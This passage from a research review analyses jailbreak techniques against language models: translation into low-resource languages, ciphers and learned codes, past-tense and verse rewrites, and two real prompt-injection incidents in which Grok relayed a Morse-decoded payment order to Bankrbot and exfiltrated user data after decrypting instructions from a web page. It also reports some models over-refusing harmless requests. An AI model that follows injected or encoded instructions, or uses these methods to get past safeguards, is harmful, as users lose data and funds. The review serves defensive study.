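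They also contrast their results with a harmful rate of 83.49% in Swahili, which they attribute to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the MultiJail study. Translation alone cannot have produced that figure. The model's average over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 14.92%, and its rate in Bengali was 28.25%, so the other two languages together account for

3 × 14.92% − 28.25% = 16.51%.

Even if Swahili accounted for all of that, its rate would be 16.5%, not far above DeepSeek's in 2026. The 83.49% presumably comes from the scenario with AIM attached. Zulu provides better evidence of a decline, from 53.1% on GPT-4 in 2023 to below 10% on GPT-4o, although the requests differed.

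Results were different for multi-turn conversations, which spread the harmful purpose over several messages that may each look innocent. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 of these from a collection in which people had already talked a model into a harmful answer in English. When they replayed the conversations message by message, the English versions succeeded 52.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 83.6% on GPT-4o mini.

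Translation made these conversations less effective. The average success rate across the seven models fell from 72.7% in English to 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa.

Other tests have found that the two techniques are more effective together. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), an automated test from 2025 found models about 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one. The largest increase in non-English conversations was 195%. The languages may also explain part of the contrast, because that test included Japanese, which translators and models handle far better than Xhosa.

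### What a better translation is worth

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the weaker results in Zulu and Xhosa to poor translation, not to stronger safeguards. They measured translation quality by comparing each original with its back-translation using BLEU, a score based on how many exact word sequences two texts share. BLEU correlated with the success of the conversations at r = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Two other measures gave correlations of 0.91 and 0.87.

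With only four translated languages, a few points can produce a correlation this strong. Chatbots probably also read and write well in the languages that Google translates well, so BLEU may partly measure the model's own ability. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, but Afrikaans had the better translations and the higher success rate, so the amount of web text alone does not explain the results.

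The researchers then gave the conversations to native speakers. Each person corrected the machine translation of the opening message, then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speakers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (no translation) | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
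| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski take the gains in Zulu and Xhosa as confirmation that translation had been the obstacle. This is hard to accept in full, because people also gained 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. They could rephrase, change tactics and respond to what the model had said, none of which a fixed script can do. The comparison also favours the native speakers because the automated rates average all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, whereas people tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini.

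Individual skill also mattered a great deal. Success rates among the Zulu speakers ranged from 29.2% to 78.8%, and the Swahili result comes from a single person.

A poor translation of the request or the answer can still make an attack fail. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported unclear answers that resulted from mistranslated requests, and *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant replies to only 80% of requests in low-resource languages, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource ones. These failures currently stop some attacks that the safeguards would miss, but they will become rarer as translators and chatbots improve.

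### Rates across 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, ran the widest test, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had answered safely in English, translation led to a harmful answer in 21.9% to 44.4% of cases on average, depending on the model. These rates are much higher than those Marx and Dunaiski found for single requests.

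The study comes from Welo Data, where Fernando Migone is vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual data for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Eleven months before Migone's paper, it announced results for ten models and 79 languages in a press release (Welo Data, 2025). The press release and the paper probably describe the same test, in which case the models are at least a year old.

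For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data drew harmful, controversial and safe prompts from several existing collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail. The company translated the prompts with commercial services, checked a sample by hand and used an automated grader to label more than 210,000 answers. It reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure.

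Migone's measure is a conditional probability:

bypass rate = P(harmful answer in the other language | safe answer in English).

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 forbidden wax requests in English and 40 of them in Zulu, including 16 that it also answered in English. The overall rate is 20 percentage points higher in Zulu. The bypass rate covers only the 80 requests that the model did not answer in English. It answers 24 of those in Zulu, so the bypass rate is 30%.

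This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of translation, but chance can inflate the bypass rate. If a model answered any request harmfully one time in four, at random, in every language, a quarter of the requests it handled safely in English would succeed in Zulu. The bypass rate would be 25% even though translation had no effect. Sending the same requests in English again would reveal this, because a quarter would succeed then too.

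The measure is also a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same answers under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. In 2025 Welo Data had reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages, and had attributed this to how much data each family has. Migone's paper is more cautious, warning that garbled translations could account for the ordering the models share. Models also depart from that ordering in different ways, and those differences survived every check. The evidence is therefore stronger that models have different weak languages than that some families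 are inherently weak.

### Models that neither understand nor refuse

Few of these studies can show whether a model understood what it was asked. Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers judge comprehension separately. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English, more than half of them about situations specific to Nigeria, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two speakers of each language scored a sample of the answers from six models, and a third person settled disagreements.

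| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 55% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 32B gave the fewest harmful answers in Yoruba because it understood only 8% of the prompts. It almost never refused. GPT-4o mini has the clearest coverage gap. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts but refused 1% of them, compared with 47% in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood even more and still refused over half, so better comprehension does not have to mean weaker safeguards.

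The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% in English, which it plainly understands, so the annotators may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to a larger share of Yoruba prompts than it was scored as understanding. It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and a repeated ethnic insult might well count as harmful.

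Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and most models understood it far better than Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English. But the success rate for harmful instructions, the category closest to the dangers providers fear most, was 27% in both languages across the six models. Requests for stereotypes about Nigerian groups succeeded most often in Pidgin, at 44%.

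### Why the measurements disagree

Three teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests in Yoruba, with very different results.

| Study | Requests | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 572 translated requests | An automated judge reading English back-translations | 82.9% complied |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | A sample of 120 from the 400 prompts | Native speakers | 11% harmful |
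| Gaikwad | 75 machine-translated requests | A small automated guard | 9.3% harmful |

The last row comes from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), a small test that an independent researcher ran on a laptop in about two hours. Llama gave no harmful answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 to 375 requests (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), although a single small guard model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked them.

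Part of the gap between 82.9% and roughly 10% may come from what each judge counted. Wang and colleagues reported compliance. The native speakers found that Llama refused no Yoruba prompts but understood very few. A judge that counts most non-refusals as compliance would therefore give it a very high rate, while one that counts only usable harmful content would give it a low rate.

Judges also make mistakes, and these can look like an effect of language. If h is the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful, then

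measured rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful in every language and the judge catches all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers in English, the measured rate of harmful answers is 14.5%. If clumsy back-translation raises the false-alarm rate to 20% in Yoruba, the measured rate there is 24%, even though the model behaved the same in both languages.

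A mistranslated request can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If a translator turns "candle wax" into "candlelight", the model may give a harmless answer about lamps, and the researchers will record a safe response to a forbidden question. But a judge who sees the original English question next to a muddled reply about candles and cloth may record the reply as harmful. Marx and Dunaiski discarded badly translated requests, which reduces this problem but leaves an unrepresentative sample, probably weighted towards short and simple sentences.

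The choice of requests affects the results as much as the choice of judge. Deng and colleagues first tried 15 requests designed to get past safeguards, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate in low-resource languages was about 55%. On the full MultiJail set, with fewer languages and human translations, it was 14.9%. In Gaikwad's test, 4.4% of standard requests in the five non-English languages got harmful answers, compared with 19.2% of requests that came with a background passage. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 41% of the Nigerian prompts in Yoruba, but to fewer than 10% of the MultiJail requests in each of Marx and Dunaiski's four languages. The Nigerian prompts succeeded 18% of the time even in English, and they included stereotypes and political falsehoods, which safeguards may block less often than requests for dangerous instructions.

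Gaikwad attributes the fall from GPT-4's 79% to Llama's 9.3% to two more years of multilingual safety training. Such training may well have helped, but comparing these two figures can't establish that, because they were measured differently. For the 79%, the attacker had a choice of four languages for every request, while the 9.3% is an average over five languages with one try in each. The models and requests also differed.

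Some models become more cautious in other languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one of two small open models refused harmful requests about equally often in twelve languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. Zhang and colleagues also found 22 commercial configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so an average over models can hide opposite effects.

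The named models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's published refusal test for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, covered seven languages, none of them low-resource. An attacker can test any new model in Zulu or Yoruba in an afternoon with a few translations.

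## Ciphers and encodings that the model can read

An attacker who does not want to depend on a translator can put a request into code instead. A short version of the wax question looks like this in two simple codes:

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| Plain English | How do I remove wax? |
| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgcmVtb3ZlIHdheD8= |
| Letter shift, one place forward | Ipx ep J sfnpwf xby? |

Like translation, a cipher or encoding helps the attacker only if the model can decode the text and the guard cannot or does not.

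Base64 writes every three characters as 24 binary digits and splits those into four groups of six, each of which selects one of 64 symbols. A filter that searches for "wax" finds nothing in the result. Adding "d2F4", the Base64 form of "wax", to the filter's word list would not help here, because that form appears only when the word begins a new group of three characters, and in this example it begins one place later. The letter shift always turns "wax" into "xby", but there are 25 possible shifts, and about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to reshuffle the alphabet, which is far too many to list. A guard therefore has to decode the text before judging it, or understand the code as well as the model does.

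An output filter can read a reply in plain English, so attackers often ask for the answer to be encoded too. The model then has to write the code as well as read it, usually with some loss of quality.

Models learn public encodings such as Base64 and Morse from the web, and a guard's developer can look up the same rules. A randomly reshuffled alphabet is not on the web, so the attacker has to teach it to the model during the conversation, and a guard that checks only the latest message will miss a rule taught earlier. A model cannot decrypt strongly encrypted text just by reading it, even with the key. It has to run a decryption program, which many assistants can now do but a guard that only classifies text cannot.

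### CipherChat

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024), Yuan, Jiao and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on the model's ability to decode. Their method, CipherChat, tells the model it is a cipher expert, explains the cipher and shows three example exchanges in cipher with harmful answers. The real request follows in the same cipher, and a simple program decodes the reply.

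The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of 11 areas, such as crime, insults and mental health, in both English and Chinese. People read 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. GPT-4 judged whether replies were unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time on the crime requests. The English results for crime were as follows.

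| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar (three-place letter shift) | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII (computer character codes) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
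| SelfCipher (no real cipher) | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

A dash marks ciphers that produced too few valid replies to be worth scoring. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not converse in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, so those ciphers did not work as attacks on it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are less safe when conversing in cipher.

Their figures allow a more precise reading. The unsafe rate counts all replies, including the invalid ones, so if nearly all unsafe replies were valid,

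unsafe rate ≈ share of valid replies × share of valid replies that are unsafe.

For ASCII, dividing the unsafe rate by the valid share gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. These figures are rough because each valid share comes from 50 replies, but they suggest that GPT-4 could read twice as many requests and was no more likely to help with the ones it read. In Chinese, the weaker model sometimes gave unsafe replies more often. When crime requests were written as Unicode character numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies 26.6% of the time and GPT-4 10.7%, although GPT-4 produced more valid replies.

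Tests on other models showed that decoding is necessary for the attack but not sufficient. The open Llama 2 and Falcon models could understand almost nothing written in ASCII or Caesar. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of its replies were unsafe. In the terms used earlier, ASCII was inside U for both GPT-4 and Claude 2, but only Claude 2's refusals extended to it.

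The harmful examples also accounted for much of the attacks' success. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. Harmful examples in plain English also had almost no effect, so the ASCII attack needed both the encoding and the harmful examples. The Morse and Caesar attacks depended less on the harmful examples. With harmless ones, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies 39.7% of the time in Morse and 25.6% in Caesar.

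#### A cipher without encryption

SelfCipher, the last row of the table, uses no encryption. Its instructions describe the conversation as being in a cipher, but the examples, the request and the answer are all in ordinary language. GPT-4's unsafe rate with SelfCipher in English was 70.9%, higher than with Morse or ASCII.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the instructions bring out a "secret cipher" that language models have of their own, but role-play is a simpler explanation. When the researchers kept the instructions but replaced the cipher's name with "English", the unsafe rate dropped to 1.0%, and when they removed the harmful examples, it dropped to 3.0%. Together, the pretence of secrecy and the examples were enough to weaken GPT-4's refusals, even though none of the text was enciphered.

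Unlike Morse, SelfCipher leaves the whole exchange visible to a guard that reads English, so a provider would gain nothing by converting the text to plain English. Some of the success credited to real ciphers may also come from this role-play, since CipherChat uses the same framing with all of them. Removing the role instructions lowered GPT-4's unsafe rate in Caesar from 73.4% to 52.8%, but raised it slightly in Morse.

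### Ciphers that the model learns in the conversation

CipherChat failed when Yuan and colleagues invented a cipher by randomly reshuffling the alphabet. Neither model could use the cipher, even after more than ten examples. The team inferred that models rely on letter ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data, but noted that another team had succeeded with invented ciphers that substitute whole words.

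Within a year, newer models could learn random letter codes from examples. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) generated random codes that replace letters with other letters or with numbers. They taught each code to a model within the conversation, then used it to send a harmful request. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so each coded symbol stands for exactly one letter. The supply of codes is practically endless, so an attacker whose first code fails can try another.

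The researchers could also adjust the difficulty by choosing how many of the 26 letters to change. With few changes, the text stayed close to English and the models refused, while the smaller models produced nonsense when many letters were changed. The attack worked best with an intermediate number of changes, which varied by model.

The researchers tested five models on the 320 requests of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A language model screened the answers, and people then removed its false alarms. For comparison, they also ran 11 known encodings, including Base64, Morse and ROT13, and computed a best-of-suite rate.

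| Model | Learned code | Codes tried per request | Best of 11 known encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

The learned codes had more attempts than the known encodings, which exaggerates their advantage. Repeated attempts more than doubled the learned codes' success rate on every model, but a single attempt with a learned code still beat the other attacks on most of the models.

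#### Whether stronger models are more exposed

Huang and colleagues argue that this weakness grows as models become more capable. Their main evidence is a smaller comparison, with 35 requests and six attempts per request, in which the attacks' peak success rate was highest against the most capable model of a family. That peak came with a code in which the model also scored best on a general knowledge test, so its harmful answers were probably more competent too.

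The full test supports the claim less clearly. Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o faced a few more attempts. In the small comparison, each request accounts for almost three percentage points, so modest differences between models mean little.

The evidence from known encodings is also mixed. The success rate of the 11 encodings fell from 39.7% to 20.9% across Haiku, Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, but nearly doubled from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. One possible reason for the fall is that Anthropic's refusal training had begun to cover public codes. A developer can train a model on codes such as Base64 and Morse, but not on every code an attacker might invent.

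In September, Rivasseau (2026) reported in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that several recent commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could communicate in invented ciphers that older models could not use, and that the recent models' refusals were often weaker when they used these ciphers.

These studies support the prediction in *Jailbroken* that stronger models would read more codes. They do not show that stronger models always give more harmful answers, because that also depends on how far refusal carries over to encoded requests. Claude 2 is the clearest counterexample, though it was tested on a public encoding, not an invented one.

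Researchers also disagree about why refusal fails in a learned code. Huang and colleagues propose computational overload: translating to and from a difficult code leaves the model with too little capacity to recognise harm. They present this as an alternative to mismatched generalisation, but their results fit both accounts. Under both, the model should refuse a text with only a few changed letters, because such a text is easy to process and also resembles the plain English in refusal training.

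#### Guards that can read the code

Huang and colleagues also tested whether guards as capable as the model, which *Jailbroken* had called for, would catch these ciphers. They placed guards before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guard was an ordinary chat model instructed to look for unsafe content, and it saw the full conversation, including the examples that taught the code. Without guards, six attempts per request produced a harmful answer for 73.8% of the HarmBench requests.

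- Guards based on GPT-4o mini cut the rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests in the same code.
- Guards based on Claude 3 Haiku cut it to nearly zero, but blocked 96% of the harmless requests, so they were mostly reacting to the code itself.
- Guards based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut it by 10 points and blocked no harmless requests.

The Sonnet guards missed most of the attacks even though they were exactly as capable as the model they protected, and they tripled the number of calls to Sonnet. A guard that can decode a text when told to may not do so reliably while classifying a conversation. These guards were also chat models following instructions, with no special training as classifiers, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a guard trained on coded examples could do.

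### Grok and Bankrbot

Codes seem to be rare in ordinary misuse. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the analysis found no sophisticated encoding, and most attackers simply claimed to have permission. However, simple codes such as Base64 may not count as sophisticated, and a code played a part in two widely reported cases that year. Both involved prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text from an outsider as a command.

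The first case, in May, began with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers public posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is an automated X account that carries out cryptocurrency transactions users request in posts. Its operator, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one, which held a token called DRB.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how an attacker reportedly used Morse code to take funds from Grok's wallet. The wallet held a Bankr membership token that expanded its ability to transfer funds. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, and Grok replied publicly with a plain English version addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB to the attacker.

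CryptoSlate puts the value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing the token's holders replied that the attacker had offered to return them only after the community obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when the two outlets reported.

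The accounts also differ on how the membership token got into the wallet. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it already there, while BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that he sent it himself. *Incident 1556* adds that he asked Grok to translate the Morse message and relay it. He later deleted the post, and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact contents remain uncertain.

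#### What the Morse code contributed

Morse code may have kept Grok, or a filter around it, from recognising a payment order. The code may not have been necessary, because no account shows that Grok would have refused to repeat the same order in plain English. Bankrbot received the order in ordinary English, so the code hid nothing from it.

The more serious failures came after the decoding. An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok's replies so that one AI system could not pass commands to another, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. Bankrbot could also send a very large sum to an unfamiliar recipient, with no spending limit and no need for a person's approval. The membership token had already expanded what the wallet could do. Bankr has since restored the block in a stronger form and told account owners about a setting that disables transactions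 ordered through replies on X.

A filter that decoded the Morse perfectly might still have let the message through, because an order to send tokens to an address contains nothing harmful in itself and Bankrbot exists to carry out such orders. This one was harmful because the wallet's owner had not authorised it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking each payment's recipient and amount against limits registered in advance, so the result does not depend on how an attacker persuaded the agent.

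Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline as part of a study of 96 failures of AI agents. None of the five current models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the transfer, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, did. The paper concludes that current models no longer make this mistake, but it included too few runs to rule out a failure rate of 11% to 20% in such cases. The original post is gone, so the reconstruction may also differ from the message that Grok received.

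### Encrypted instructions on a web page

In the second case, a tool rather than the model did the decoding. On 20 August 2026, Adversa AI, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, published *Zero-click Grok data theft*. The attack starts when a user asks Grok's web chat to summarise a page that an attacker controls. The page contains encrypted text, the material needed to make the key, and a request to decrypt the text.

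Grok ran the decryption in its code environment and then followed the decrypted instructions. It put the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation into a web address and opened that address, which sent the data to the attacker. The user saw no warning and approved nothing.

The text was encrypted with AES-256, a strong encryption standard, so a guard that only classifies text cannot decipher it, even though the page also supplies everything needed to decrypt it. Adversa AI also argues that the model treats the decrypted text as more trustworthy because it is output from the model's own code rather than text from a web page. This is plausible, but the company reports no success rates and no comparison with the same instructions in plain text.

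Adversa says it reported the attack to xAI on 3 June, and that xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa could still reproduce the theft on 19 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data.

Grok had leaked data before without any encryption. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a 2024 attack in which instructions in an image led Grok to send a user's information to an outside server. Encryption gave attackers a new way to get instructions past a filter, but to steal data they still needed Grok to combine it with an outside web address and open that address without asking the user. Requiring the user's approval for new destinations would have interrupted both attacks.

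Adversa's lead researcher told The Register, in *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, that the data theft does not work on Google's Gemini because its code environment cannot reach outside websites. Encryption could still serve as a jailbreak, however. In Adversa's test, the user supplied the encrypted text directly. Gemini decrypted it, wrote instructions for an incendiary weapon and encrypted them before replying, so the output filter received only ciphertext.

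The Gemini test involved no wallet or outside connection, so the attack worked mainly because of the coverage gap, although the decrypted text also contained a false notice that the safety policy was off. Adversa did not report the jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes such attacks. The jailbreak's success rate on Gemini had nonetheless fallen sharply by August, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

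## Paraphrase and round-trip translation, by attackers and by defenders

An attacker can also keep a request in ordinary English and change only its style. The model then needs no lesson in a cipher, and the answer comes back ready to read. The wax question could take any of these forms:

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| Past tense | How did people get candle wax out of tablecloths? |
| Archaic style | Pray, by what art may one draw the taper's drippings from fine linen? |
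| Verse | The candle wept upon my cloth last night. / What craft will turn the linen back to white? |
| Formal notation | Let C be a cloth and w a deposit of wax on it. Find operations that remove w and preserve C. |

A fluent reader and a capable model both understand all four, but the four can still fall outside S, the set of inputs in which the safeguards reliably recognise harm. This is because S depends on the examples in safety training, not on language boundaries. If most of those examples are blunt questions in the present tense, a model may learn to react to the bluntness as well as the harm.

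If attackers use a program to turn a plain question into a poem, defenders can use the same program to turn the poem back into a plain question before the chatbot reads it.

### Asking in the past tense

In 2024, putting harmful requests in the past tense was enough to get past the refusal training of many leading models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They allowed 20 rewrites per request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. With GPT-4o, the rewrites succeeded for 88% of the requests, compared with 1% when the requests were made directly.

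The 20 tries account for part of that rise. The rate on the first try alone was 57%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1%. Twenty independent tries at 57% would have broken practically every request, so the attack failed on about one request in eight for some reason that rewording did not change. The final rate also depended on the judge, at 88% with GPT-4, 73% with a rule-based check and 65% with Llama 3 70B.

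Rewriting the requests in the future tense worked less well. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent, but they did not test either explanation. For most models, the attack nearly always worked on hacking and fraud but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense.

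Guards also missed many of the rewritten requests. The input filter on OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The answers that got through were often less detailed than those from earlier models.

A developer who anticipates the past-tense attack can train a model to resist it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the share of borderline but harmless requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. The researchers expect that more data would improve this trade-off.

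### Turning requests into verse

Rewriting a request as verse alters it more thoroughly, and the main test of this used newer models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on 25 models from nine providers. For the first, they wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit request about a subject such as hacking or weapons. For the second, the open model DeepSeek-R1 converted 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into verse, using one fixed instruction and five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Each model received each prompt once.

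| Model | Hand-written poems | Benchmark requests in prose | The same requests in automatic verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 95% | 7.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
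| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The hand-written poems have higher rates, but there are only 20 of them, so a single poem moves a model's rate by five percentage points. They also cover different requests from the benchmark, so the difference between 62% and 43% does not measure what a human poet adds. The automatic conversion matters more for safety because anyone with access to a language model can apply it to a whole list of requests, without talent or adjustments for each request.

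The method's success varied by provider, although the paper's title calls it universal. Automatically rewriting requests as verse worked for most requests on models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Google, Qwen and Moonshot, but for only 8.7% on OpenAI's models and 5.2% on Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. Some developers had evidently trained models whose refusals carried over to verse, whether or not they had poetry in mind.

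Within the GPT-5 family, smaller models answered fewer of the hand-written poems. GPT-5 answered 10%, GPT-5 mini 5% and GPT-5 nano none. One explanation Bisconti and colleagues offer is that small models fail to work out the request behind a metaphor. If so, verse would resemble the ciphers that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode.

The absolute rates are somewhat uncertain because of how the answers were judged. Three open models voted on each answer, and their instructions counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, so a willing but vague reply could be counted as unsafe. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested. The researchers checked the votes against human labels for 600 answers and found strong agreement. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same judges used the same instructions for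 both.

The same group later also got past models' safeguards by hiding requests in short stories, with an average attack success rate of 71.3% across 26 models (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*).

#### Why verse works

The group then looked for the feature that makes a poem effective. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used one open model, Qwen3-14B, which answered 10.4% of the benchmark requests in prose and 46.9% in verse. They took 30 pairs of prose and verse and changed one feature at a time, removing it from poems that had worked and adding it to prose that had failed.

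No single poetic device was necessary. Removing the rhyme scheme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding one to the prose made it answer 7 of 30 requests that it had refused. Rhyme contributed only indirectly in those seven cases, because the researchers had replaced words that usually trigger a refusal with less obvious synonyms to make the lines rhyme. Refusals returned when they deliberately put the harmful terms back into the poems, but not when they substituted moderately neutral terms.

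Sorokoletova and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new word of an answer draws on each earlier word. The classifiers could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but successful attacks from failed ones only about 66% of the time. Verse therefore changes the model's attention patterns, but this does little to make it refuse. Attention is only one part of the computation, so there may be a stronger signal of harm elsewhere in the model, as the multilingual studies found in activations.

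Thirty pairs on one model are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the past-tense study, in which requests full of telltale words were the hardest to disguise. It is also encouraging for defenders, because if much of an attack's effectiveness comes from avoiding certain words, a rewriting tool that restores the common words should remove that advantage.

### Notation, tone and register

Formal notation gives a clean test of whether unusual symbols are enough to confuse a model. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared two ways of rewriting harmful requests. In one, a helper model recast each request as a genuine problem in set theory, logic or quantum mechanics. In the other, a fixed rule scattered mathematical symbols through the request or cut it into pieces that the target model had to reassemble.

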